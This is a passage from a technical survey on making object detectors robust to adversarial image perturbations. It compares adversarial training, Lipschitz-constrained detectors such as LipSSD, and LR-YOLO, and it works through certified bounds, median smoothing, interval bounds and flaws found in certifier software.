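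The choice of baseline matters even more, because for four of the six attacks the MTD-SSD versions with and without batch normalisation differ by more than the effect of the constraint. If Lébé and colleagues had compared SLipSSD-MTD only with the version that keeps batch normalisation, as in the original work, the constraint would have appeared to add between 6 and 23 points under every attack.

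The evidence is stronger for adding adversarial training to a constrained detector than for adding the constraint to an adversarially trained one. Adding MTD to SLipSSD raises its scores under attack by 10 to 40 points and lowers its clean mAP by only 3.9. Someone who already needs a constrained detector therefore has good reason to train it on attacked images too.

The constraint plausibly helps against unseen attacks because it limits sensitivity in every direction, while adversarial training reduces the loss along the directions that its own attacks find. But the two detectors also differ in clean accuracy, and a different training budget or temperature could change how either one trades accuracy for robustness. Comparing several versions of each would show whether the combination is better at equal clean mAP. Repeated runs would also help, since gaps of 1.4 and 1.6 points could be due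 to chance.

Lébé and colleagues did not try MTD with LipSSD, or on KITTI or LARD. KITTI is the most interesting omission, because SLipSSD loses no clean accuracy there and combining it with MTD might lose only a little. They also did not test stronger adversarial training recipes or attacks bounded in the ℓ∞ norm.

With one-step attacks, MTD takes roughly three times as long as ordinary training, and the constraint doubles the time, so using both could take about six times as long. Orthogonalising the kernels once per update and reusing them for the attack would bring the factor closer to four, since the weights don't change while the attack is being computed.

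### Stronger tests and robust backbones

Li and colleagues show how easily a weak test can make a defence look stronger than it is. Earlier work on detectors had used PGD with steps as large as the whole budget. If such an attack starts from the clean image, it can only leave a pixel value unchanged or move it to its upper or lower limit. Li and colleagues instead used 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget.

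AARD, a detector from 2022, has a component designed to distinguish attacked images from clean ones and adjust the network accordingly. Its developers reported a score of 41.5 under the classification attack, but with the smaller steps and the same budget, Li and colleagues measured 0.7, below the 1.3 of an undefended SSD. They found that the component detected only large perturbations, so an attack made of small steps evaded it. A Lipschitz constraint can't fail in this way because it doesn't depend on detecting an attack, but the attacks used to measure its benefit can still be too weak.

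Their second finding concerns pretraining. Earlier defences started from a backbone trained on ordinary ImageNet images and introduced attacks only when training the detector. Li and colleagues started from a backbone that had already gone through adversarial training on ImageNet. They tested this with Faster R-CNN on Pascal VOC, with attacks of up to 8 grey levels:

| Starting backbone | Backbone learning rate | Optimiser | Clean | Classification attack | Localisation attack |
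|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From an ordinary trained detector | Normal | SGD | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 |
| Robust | Normal | SGD | 64.7 | 29.0 | 49.0 |
| Robust | Normal | AdamW | 54.2 | 21.2 | 40.4 |
| Robust | Zero (frozen) | AdamW | 64.5 | 30.0 | 49.9 |
| Robust | One tenth | AdamW | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 |

With the same optimiser and learning rate, the robust backbone added 10 points under the classification attack and 6 on clean images. Most of the benefit remained when the backbone was frozen. This benefit nearly disappeared with AdamW at the normal learning rate, probably because large updates overwrote the robust features. Training with an ordinary backbone for up to ten times as long did not close the gap.

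The results were similar on COCO, a larger dataset with 80 classes, with attacks of up to 4 grey levels. With the same robust ResNet-50 backbone, Faster R-CNN, FCOS and the transformer-based DN-DETR scored 25.5, 25.2 and 27.7 under the classification attack. With ConvNeXt-T, a more robust backbone, all three scored about 32. Changing the backbone therefore mattered more than changing the type of detector.

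Li and colleagues suggest that perturbations grow as they pass through the layers, so suppressing them early helps. The same reasoning leads from layer constants to a global bound. It also fits Lébé and colleagues' decision to constrain the backbone and leave the box head unconstrained.

The training method, FreeAT, takes about as long as ordinary training. It uses each backward pass to compute gradients for both the weights and the pixels, then updates the detector and the perturbation together. It repeats each batch four times but makes a quarter as many passes through the dataset. Full adversarial training with ten attack steps gave almost the same scores (68.9 clean and 32.4 under the classification attack) but took about ten times as long. Adversarial pretraining on ImageNet takes three to four times as long as ordinary pretraining, but several robust backbones are publicly available.

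Like ordinary pretrained weights, these backbones don't fit LipSSD's orthogonal layers, so a constrained detector would need its own robust pretraining. No one has compared Li and colleagues' detectors directly with LipSSD, and the published scores don't show which is more robust because they come from attacks that use different norms.

### LR-YOLO

Training can also lower a detector's sensitivity without imposing a hard limit. *Delving into Cascaded Instability* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) presents LR-YOLO, which is trained this way to improve detection in haze and poor light. The usual method cleans up the image with a restoration network before detection, but small errors in the restored image can then disrupt the detections.

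Zhao and colleagues measured the sensitivity of both networks on Pascal VOC images with artificial haze. For each image, they computed the norm of the *Jacobian*, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the pixels. This norm measures how strongly the network amplifies a tiny change to the image. The norm was between 1 and 3.5 for the restoration network and nearly ten times as large for YOLOv8.

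LR-YOLO trains one backbone for both tasks. A small extra branch takes features from the first three stages of the backbone and reconstructs the clean image, and the training loss becomes

detection loss + 10 × restoration loss + 0.01 × ‖∇θ f‖.

The last term penalises sensitivity to changes in the weights, not in the image. During training, LR-YOLO's largest measured Jacobian norm stayed below those of YOLOv8 and the two-network system. The table gives mAP@50 for the YOLOv8-based versions, with ConvIR as the restoration network for haze and Retinexformer for low light.

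| Detector | Artificial haze | Real haze | Artificial low light | Real low light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 | 54.3 | 45.3 | 63.4 | 50.0 |
| Restoration network, then YOLOv8 | 80.5 | 49.3 | 67.8 | 47.6 |
| LR-YOLOv8 | 83.3 | 53.2 | 71.7 | 54.5 |

On real low-light photographs, restoring the image before running the detector made detection worse, while LR-YOLO improved it. On real haze, LR-YOLOv8 scored 7.9 points higher than plain YOLOv8. Zhao and colleagues' baseline, which omits the two extra loss terms, scored 49.3, so the terms account for 3.9 of those points.

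None of this gives a global bound. The largest Jacobian norm over a set of images is only a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant, because some other image may have a larger one. The extra loss terms discourage sensitivity but don't forbid it. Zhao and colleagues also derive an inequality for how the backbone's Lipschitz constant changes during training:

rate of change ≤ −λγ + ξ(t).

Here λ is the weight of the restoration loss, γ measures how much learning to restore images reduces sensitivity, and ξ(t) is the effect of the detection loss. If ξ(t) is larger than λγ, the Lipschitz constant can still grow. The derivation assumes that γ is positive, which is close to assuming the conclusion. Even when the inequality guarantees a decrease, it doesn't determine what value the constant reaches.

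A hard Lipschitz bound may be poorly suited to haze. Haze that lets through 40% of the light from an object reduces the object's contrast to 40%. Restoring that contrast means amplifying it by a factor of 2.5, which is within the range Zhao and colleagues measured for the restoration network. A 1-Lipschitz detector can't amplify contrast, so in the earlier car example the largest possible lead would fall from 1.22 to 0.49.

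Zhao and colleagues also compared other training methods on real haze. Spectral-norm regularisation scored 50.1, slightly above the baseline of 49.3, while adversarial training with PGD scored 40.8. Training against tiny worst-case perturbations evidently doesn't prepare a detector for a large natural change. A detector that handles natural changes may also fail against attacks, but they tested LR-YOLO only on weather and lighting.

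### Choosing a defence

Adversarial training from a robust backbone has the best evidence for defending against known attacks on varied everyday images. A Lipschitz constraint is more attractive when the attack is unknown, or on data like KITTI, where it reduces accuracy only slightly. It is the only approach in the table that sets a bound before training. Proofs for individual detections require other tools, such as randomised smoothing or formal verification. The training compute figures for MTD and the combination are estimates based on the number of passes through the network.

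| Approach | Best suited to | Training time | Extra cost at inference | Bound set before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTD | Known attacks, with some protection against others | About 3× with one-step attacks | None | No |
| Adversarial training from a robust backbone | Known attacks, especially with ℓ∞ budgets | About 1× with FreeAT, if a robust backbone is available | None | No |
| Lipschitz constraint | Unknown attacks with small ℓ2 budgets | About 2× | None | Yes, for class scores |
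| Lipschitz constraint with MTD | Known and unknown ℓ2 attacks | About 4× to 6× | None | Yes, for class scores |
| LR-YOLO | Haze and low light | About 8 hours on one GPU for Pascal VOC | None if the restoration branch is removed | No |

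## Working out the global bound and what it guarantees

Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a limit on how far a perturbation can move a detector's class scores. For LipSSD, the limit is 1 or 3 times the length of the perturbation, depending on the feature map. This is enough to certify the label of a single candidate box from one run of the network, but not a final detection, because LipSSD sets no limit in advance on how far the box coordinates can move, and non-maximum suppression makes each detection depend on other boxes.

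### The bound for the whole detector

Up to conv4_3, every operation in LipSSD has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so their product is also at most 1. The overlapping max-pooling layer after conv5_3 has a constant of 3, which raises the bound to 3 for the five later feature maps. The constrained class head does not increase these bounds. The bound for conv4_3 assumes that LipSSD leaves out the original SSD's normalisation of that map. Including it would make the bound useless there.

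For one candidate box, only the bound of its own map matters. For all the class scores together, the concatenation rule gives a bound of √(1² + 5 × 3²) = √46, or about 6.8.

In SLipSSD, the scaling factors √(fan-out / fan-in) multiply too. Most of them cancel, because the output channels of one layer are the input channels of the next. Up to conv4_3, the product is

√(64/3) · √(64/64) · √(128/64) · … · √(512/512) = √(512/3) ≈ 13.

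This figure is calculated from Lébé and colleagues' definition of the factor, and they don't publish it themselves. The calculation assumes that fan-in and fan-out both include the kernel area. If only fan-in included it, each 3 × 3 convolution would contribute another factor of 1/3, and the ten convolutions up to conv4_3 would reduce the bound to about 0.0002. Since they report that the scaling increases the Lipschitz constant, the assumption is almost certainly right.

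| Feature map | Default boxes | Bound in LipSSD | Bound in SLipSSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv4_3 | 5,776 | 1 | 13.1 |
| fc7 | 2,166 | 3 | 55.4 |
| conv8_2 | 600 | 3 | 39.2 |
| conv9_2, conv10_2 and conv11_2 | 190 | 3 | 27.7 |
| Box coordinates, all maps | 8,732 | No limit set in advance | No limit set in advance |

The SLipSSD column lists bounds for the feature maps. The bound for the scores can be lower if the class head also has the factor. In the original SSD, the head for conv4_3 turns 512 channels into 84 (four boxes with 21 scores each), which would give a bound of √(84/3), or about 5.3.

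### The certificate for one box

Suppose a candidate box has a list of scores F(x), and class a leads the runner-up by a margin m. The certificate guarantees that a stays on top for every perturbation shorter than

m / (L√2).

The proof takes three steps:

1. A perturbation δ changes the list of scores by some vector Δ. By the definition of the Lipschitz constant, ‖Δ‖ ≤ L‖δ‖.
2. The lead of a over any other class b changes by Δ_a − Δ_b. This is the dot product of Δ with a vector that has 1 in position a, −1 in position b and 0 elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the lead can shrink by at most √2 · ‖Δ‖, and therefore by at most √2 · L‖δ‖.
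3. The lead over b starts at m or more. It stays positive as long as √2 · L‖δ‖ < m, and dividing by √2 · L gives the radius.

With a margin of 1.2, the certified radius is 0.85 for a box from conv4_3, where L = 1, and 0.28 for a box from a later map, where L = 3. Certifying a box at ε = 3, the main budget on Pascal VOC, requires a margin of 4.24 when L = 1 and 12.7 when L = 3. In SLipSSD, a margin of 1.2 at conv4_3 gives a radius of 0.065. SLipSSD's margins are probably larger than LipSSD's, but they would have to be 13 times as large to certify the same radius.

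Small, faint objects can't have margins this large, for the same reason that they limit robustness on LARD. A detector can be certified correct at ε = 3 both with and without an object only if removing the object changes the image by at least 6, twice the budget. If the object differs from its background by 0.05 in each colour channel, it has to cover about 4,800 pixels, or 69 × 69. If the difference is 0.2, about 17 × 17 pixels is enough.

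A sharper calculation can increase the radius without a trade-off. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, use a separate bound for every pair of classes. Each bound is the product of the constants of all layers but the last, multiplied by the length of the difference between the two classes' weight rows in the last layer.

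This could help LipSSD considerably. The class head is a 3 × 3 convolution, and each box uses only one window of the feature map. If RKO's correction for overlapping windows is 1/3, the rows for one box are perpendicular and have length 1/3, so their difference has length √2/3 instead of √2. A margin of 1.2 at conv4_3 then gives a radius of 2.5 instead of 0.85. But the correction also makes a margin of 1.2 harder to reach, so the sharper calculation mainly offsets that effect.

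### From one box to many

A single box with a radius of 0.85 is not safe from an attack with ε = 3, but the attacker can't overturn many such boxes at once. Massena and colleagues use this idea to certify semantic segmentation. Each pixel has its own scores, so the squared lengths of the changes to different pixels add up. If overturning pixel i takes a perturbation of at least Rᵢ, then overturning a set of pixels takes a budget ε with

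sum of Rᵢ² ≤ ε².

To find the worst case, they sort the pixels by radius and count how many of the least robust ones can change within the budget ε. Suppose an image has 10,000 correctly labelled pixels, each with a radius of 0.01, and ε = 0.1. No pixel is certified individually at this budget, but at most 0.1² / 0.01² = 100 of them can change at once, so at least 99% keep their labels.

The same calculation works for LipSSD's class scores. For boxes from conv4_3 with a margin of 1.2, R² is 0.72, so an attacker with ε = 3 can change the labels of at most 12 boxes, since ε²/R² = 9/0.72 = 12.5. If 13 such boxes cover one large object, at least one keeps its label. No one has published this calculation for a detector, and it would be a useful first certificate because it needs only the scores LipSSD already computes.

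Segmentation results give a rough idea of realistic budgets. Massena and colleagues measured the share of pixels in street scenes that are guaranteed to keep their correct label. They compared their method with SegCertify, which uses *randomised smoothing*. SegCertify runs an unconstrained network on many noisy copies of the image and certifies the labels that appear often enough.

| ε | Method | Certified pixels | Passes per image | Time per image |
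|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lipschitz bound | 81.8% | 1 | About 0.1 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 83.1% | 80 | 62.1 s |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz bound | 77.3% | 1 | About 0.1 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 84.8% | 120 | 63.3 s |

The Lipschitz bound is about 600 times faster, and at ε = 0.1 it is almost as good. But a perturbation of 0.1 is small for a 1024 × 1024 image. Spread evenly, it changes each value by about 0.014 grey levels, and the attacks on LipSSD at this resolution used a budget ten times as large.

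They also trained a network to find polyps in images from inside the bowel, a test closer to the question of whether a detector can miss an object. They calculated an upper limit on the share of polyp pixels that an attack could make the network miss, which was 61% at ε = 0.1, 77% at ε = 0.2 and 87% at ε = 0.3. At ε = 0.3, the certificate therefore guarantees only that the network finds at least 13% of the polyp pixels. Actual attacks may do less damage, because the calculation allows any change in the scores within the permitted length, including changes that no image could cause.

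### Thresholding

Keeping the top label doesn't guarantee that a box survives the confidence cut-off, but the Lipschitz constant limits this too. If a class has confidence p, its *odds* are p/(1 − p). The logarithm of the odds is the score of the class minus a smooth version of the maximum of the other scores, and its gradient with respect to the scores has a length of at most √2. A perturbation of length ε can therefore multiply or divide the odds by at most

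e^(√2 · L · ε).

A confidence of 0.9 means odds of 9. For L = 1 and ε = 1, the odds can fall by a factor of 4.1 to 2.2, which is a confidence of 0.69. The table gives the radius within which a box can't cross the cut-off, for L = 1:

| Cut-off | Box with confidence 0.9 stays above it | Box with confidence 0.001 stays below it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (original SSD) | 4.80 | 1.63 |
| 0.5 | 1.55 | 4.88 |

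Raising the cut-off makes it easier to certify that no false detection appears, but harder to certify that a detection stays. Ruling out false detections is the harder of the two, because the highest object confidence among the background boxes determines the radius. If the softmax multiplies the scores by a temperature τ, all the radii in the table must be divided by τ. A higher temperature also makes confidences as extreme as these easier to reach.

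### Non-maximum suppression

In non-maximum suppression, a change in one box's score can remove another box whose own score hasn't changed. Suppose two people stand side by side. Box A covers the person on the left with a confidence of 0.81, box C covers the person on the right with 0.70, and box B straddles both with 0.80. B overlaps both A and C by more than the threshold, but A and C hardly overlap. Normally A suppresses B, and the detector reports A and C. If an attack raises B's score just above A's, B suppresses both A and C, and the detector reports one badly placed box.

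To rule this out, A's confidence has to stay above B's. If both boxes come from the same feature map, the difference between their log-odds can change by at most 2Lε. For confidences of 0.81 and 0.80 the difference is 0.064, so with L = 1 the certified radius is 0.032. Near-ties like this are common among SSD's neighbouring boxes, so the certified radius for one exact box will often be close to zero.

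A weaker guarantee avoids the problem. If a candidate stays above the cut-off, the final list contains either that candidate or the box that suppressed it, which has the same class and overlaps it with an IoU above 0.45. This fails only if SSD's limit of 200 detections per image removes the surviving box, which a fabrication attack could cause.

This guarantee ensures that a box of the right class remains near the candidate, but mAP@50 also requires that box to have an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box. Because 1 − IoU satisfies the triangle inequality, the surviving box's IoU with the true box is at least its IoU with the candidate plus the candidate's IoU with the true box, minus 1. With a suppression threshold of 0.45 and a candidate whose IoU with the true box is 0.8, this lower bound is only 0.45 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.25. A threshold of 0.7 would raise the bound to 0.5, but the detector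 would then report more duplicates.

### What a bounded box head would add

This analysis gives a box's position relative to a candidate, which can itself move in LipSSD. Lébé and colleagues don't claim a certificate, and they name box regression, IoU matching and non-maximum suppression as the obstacles to one.

The missing bound on the coordinates can be computed after training, because the box head is then a fixed linear map applied to features with a known bound. For one box from conv4_3, the map is a matrix with 4 rows and 4,608 columns, and its spectral norm is easy to compute. Multiplying this norm by the bound for the features gives a constant B for the box's four outputs. B exists even if the head is unconstrained during training, but constraining the head would keep B small.

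SSD's four outputs shift the centre of a default box, in units of its width and height, and scale its sides exponentially. If the predicted box is the same size as the default box, changing the outputs by a total length of up to 0.25 keeps the IoU between the old and new boxes above 0.5. The worst case is close to a diagonal shift. Dividing 0.25 by B gives a certified radius of 0.25 for B = 1 and 0.083 for B = 3. Many implementations multiply the outputs by 0.1 for position and 0.2 for size, which raises the radius for B = 1 to about 2.4. B = 1 would then be a much stricter constraint, because the head would need larger outputs to move a box the same distance.

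*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple rule for finding the lowest possible IoU between the predicted box and the true box. If each of the four edges has a known lower and upper limit, the lowest IoU always occurs at one of the 16 boxes that have every edge at a limit, unless opposite edges can meet, in which case it is 0. Suppose the prediction exactly matches a true box of 100 × 100 pixels and each edge can move by 10 pixels. The worst case is a box that shrinks on all sides to 80 × 80, with an IoU of 0.64. If each edge can move by 15 pixels, the worst IoU is 0.49, which is below the 50% threshold, so the certificate fails.

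A certified Lipschitz detector would need to check three things for each detection: that its confidence stays above the cut-off, that the lowest of the 16 IoUs is high enough, and that it still scores higher than every overlapping detection of the same class. Each check would give a radius, and the smallest of the three would be the certificate. To certify a lower limit on mAP, the detector would also have to bound the number of new false detections and the changes in ranking. Every step except running the network is simple arithmetic, so the certificate would add little to the time per image. Whether the radii would be large enough to be useful is unknown.

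### Median smoothing

Chiang and colleagues avoid most of these difficulties by treating the whole detector, including non-maximum suppression, as a black box. Their method, *median smoothing*, works with any detector and needs no retraining:

1. Make many copies of the image and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each.
2. Remove most of the noise with a denoising network, and run the detector on every copy.
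3. Match the detections across the copies by sorting them and grouping them by label or by position in the image.
4. For every coordinate of every box, report the median over all copies.

The certificate comes from other percentiles of the same results. For a perturbation of length ε, the median can't move below the percentile Φ(−ε/σ) or above Φ(ε/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ε = σ, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. If the left edge of a car lies between pixels 98 and 103 in the middle 68% of the copies, no perturbation of length σ can move the reported edge outside that range. The label counts as a fifth coordinate, and it has a certificate only if its upper and lower limits are equal.

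They use the median because one extreme value can shift a mean a long way. The limits on a mean depend on the largest and smallest outputs the detector could ever produce, while the limits on a median depend only on how closely the results for this image agree.

The matching step is fragile. If the detector finds an extra dog in some copies, every later box in a simple list moves down one place, and the coordinates of different objects get mixed up. Grouping the boxes by label prevents the extra dog box from shifting the car boxes.

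Chiang and colleagues applied the method to YOLOv3, Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN on the COCO dataset, and described it as the first certified defence for object detectors. The method's main drawback is computation time. According to Lébé and colleagues, one smoothed detection took 2,000 runs of the detector, so a detector that takes 20 milliseconds per image would need 40 seconds. The guarantee also holds only with high probability, because the percentiles are estimated from a sample.

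Large budgets are also a problem. For ε = 3σ, the limits are the 0.13th and 99.87th percentiles, and only two or three of 2,000 copies lie beyond each. Certifying the Pascal VOC budget of ε = 3 would therefore require noise with a standard deviation of around 1, as large as the whole range from black to white. Chiang and colleagues' examples show certificates for ε = 0.36.

### Interval bounds and IoU verification

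*Interval bound propagation* follows a range of possible values through the network instead of a single value. If each pixel can change by up to r, the output of a linear unit can change by up to r times the sum of its absolute weights. The next layer starts from these ranges. The method suits ℓ∞ limits on the perturbation and takes little more computation than running the network twice.

The ranges from interval arithmetic are often too wide because the method does not track how values depend on each other. For x between −0.1 and 0.1, x − x is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Networks usually have to be trained with interval bounds to keep the ranges from growing too wide.

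In 2025, Ashutosh Kumar Nirala and Soumalya Sarkar used interval bounds to train and certify a runway detector based on YOLOv2. According to Lébé and colleagues, the detector worked on 128 × 128 crops from LARD, which have 1/64 as many pixels as the images in the LipSSD tests. Also in 2025, Noémie Cohen and colleagues proposed a formal method for calculating the worst IoU that any perturbation in a given set can cause. The method covers detectors that look for a single object, so boxes for different objects don't compete. Lébé and colleagues consider neither approach ready for large detectors and datasets.

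Exact verification is unlikely to fill the gap soon. Brau and colleagues point out that it is NP-complete for ordinary ReLU networks, so its running time can grow exponentially with network size. Massena and colleagues note that even in the best-known verification competitions, the segmentation networks have fewer than a million parameters.

| Route | What it guarantees | Cost at inference | Where researchers have applied it |
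|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz margin | Label of a candidate box | One run | Classification and segmentation; not yet detection |
| Median smoothing | Position and label of final detections, with high probability | About 2,000 runs | COCO, with three standard detectors |
| Interval bounds | Outputs of a detector under ℓ∞ perturbations | About two runs | Runways in 128 × 128 crops |
| IoU verification | Worst-case position of one object | Depends on the verifier | Single-object detectors |

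### How loose the bound can be

In *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP Beyond Slope-Restricted Activations*, Pauli, Havens and colleagues (2024) examined how far the product of layer constants can exceed the true constant in networks with MaxMin activations. They trained the networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, without constraining the weights.

They compared the product with a tighter upper bound from *semidefinite programming*, an optimisation method that accounts for how the layers interact. They also calculated the gradient at 200,000 random inputs. The largest value is a lower bound on the true constant, so the constant lies between the first two columns of numbers.

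| Network | Largest sampled value | Semidefinite bound | Product of layer constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 16 units each | 21.0 | 22.6 | 23.5 |
| 5 layers, 64 units each | 232 | 387 | 521 |
| 8 layers, 256 units each | 207 | 642 | 934 |
| 18 layers, 128 units each | 536 | 24,271 | 74,167 |

The product is nearly exact for the shallowest network, but for the deepest it is at least three times too large and possibly more than a hundred times. A certificate based on the product would be too small by the same factor.

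Pauli and colleagues add that the constant of 1 is exact if every layer preserves gradient norms. LipSSD doesn't fully meet this condition because most of its convolutions use RKO, which typically shrinks the signal. Its true constant at conv4_3 could therefore be well below 1.

The tighter method is impractical for a detector. It took about ten minutes for the network with 8 layers of 256 units, and conv4_3 alone outputs 739,328 values. Measuring the spectral norm of each finished convolution and multiplying the results can tighten the bound with less computation. If the ten convolutions up to conv4_3 had norms of 0.9 instead of 1, the bound would drop to 0.35 and every radius would be 2.9 times as large.

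### When software gets the bound wrong

A loose bound weakens the certificates but keeps them valid, whereas a bound that is too small produces false ones. Power iteration tends to give bounds that are too small because it underestimates the spectral norm.

In the earlier example, dividing the weights by the first estimate of 2.86 instead of the true norm of 3 leaves a layer with a constant of 1.05. The constants of twenty such layers multiply to 2.6, so a claimed radius of 0.85 would really be 0.33. LipSSD's Björck iterations correct such small errors during training, but software that measures the finished network has to avoid them separately.

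*Gram iteration*, which Brau and colleagues recommend, approaches the spectral norm from above. It starts from the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which is never less than the spectral norm. For the same matrix, this is √10, or 3.16. Replacing W with WᵀW squares every singular value, so the largest one accounts for more of the sum. Repeating the calculation on WᵀW and taking the square root of the result gives 3.009, and another round gives 3.00006. If the program stops early, the certificate is slightly too small instead of too large.

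Tobler and colleagues showed how badly a certifier can fail. They examined the published code of a well-known method for training and certifying Lipschitz classifiers, and found three flaws:

- **Rescaled weights.** They trained an ordinary MNIST classifier with 98.45% accuracy and no special robustness. They then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last, which leaves the product of the constants practically unchanged. A bug caused the certifier to calculate far too small a constant. It reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust at ε = 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of them.
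- **Tied scores.** The certifier accepted any output whose scores were all equal, at any budget, although the smallest change can break a tie. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that produces such an output.
- **Rounding.** With very small weights, floating-point arithmetic gave a Lipschitz constant of 0, which would make every prediction robust to everything.

The 98.42% result shows that someone could publish a fragile model and have standard software certify it. The result came from a deliberately altered network, so it doesn't measure how often the certifier is wrong in normal use.

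Their own certifier calculates upper bounds with exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers, and they used the program verifier Dafny to prove that the code does what the theorem requires. It handles only fully connected ReLU networks, so it can't certify LipSSD. It also doesn't cover some floating-point problems, because the network itself still runs with rounded numbers.

For a detector, the most useful precaution is to calculate the bound from the exported weights, with a method that errs on the high side. Attacking certified boxes is a good second check, because a single successful attack within a certified radius proves that the calculation contains an error.

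### Converting the certificate to ℓ∞

If each of n pixel values changes by at most r, the perturbation's ℓ2 norm is at most r√n, so dividing an ℓ2 radius by √n gives an ℓ∞ radius.

Dividing by √n makes the radius very small for images. With 300 × 300 pixels, √n is about 520, so a radius of 0.85 becomes 0.0016, or 0.42 grey levels. At 1024 × 1024 it becomes 0.12 grey levels. Both are below one level, so neither certificate covers an attack that changes every value in a stored image by one grey level.

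| ℓ∞ radius to certify | Margin needed at 300 × 300, L = 1 | Margin needed at 1024 × 1024, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 grey level | 2.9 | 9.8 |
| 4 grey levels | 11.5 | 39.3 |
| 8 grey levels | 23.1 | 78.7 |

Converting an ℓ2 bound to an ℓ∞ bound also makes it looser. For their smallest network, Pauli and colleagues got an ℓ∞ bound of 633 by multiplying the ℓ2 bound by √784, because MNIST images have 784 pixels. Calculating the ℓ∞ bound directly gave 203, and the largest sampled value was 142.

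Another option is to constrain the layers in the ℓ∞ norm from the start. The certificate is then m/(2L), because one score can fall by Lε while another rises by Lε. But Zhang, Jiang and colleagues proved in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* that this severely limits networks whose activations act on one value at a time, such as ReLU. One of their examples is the rule "at least one of the d input values is 1", where each value is either 0 or 1. A suitable 1-Lipschitz function can certify a radius of 1/2 on every such input. No constrained network with these activations can certify more than 1/(2d) on all of them, however large the network is.

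Sorting activations such as GroupSort do not have this limit, but with groups of two, some functions need a depth proportional to d. Zhang and colleagues' sorting-based ℓ∞ network gave better certificates for image classification than earlier Lipschitz networks. No one has built a detector this way, so the only ℓ∞ guarantees for detectors so far come from interval bounds on small images.
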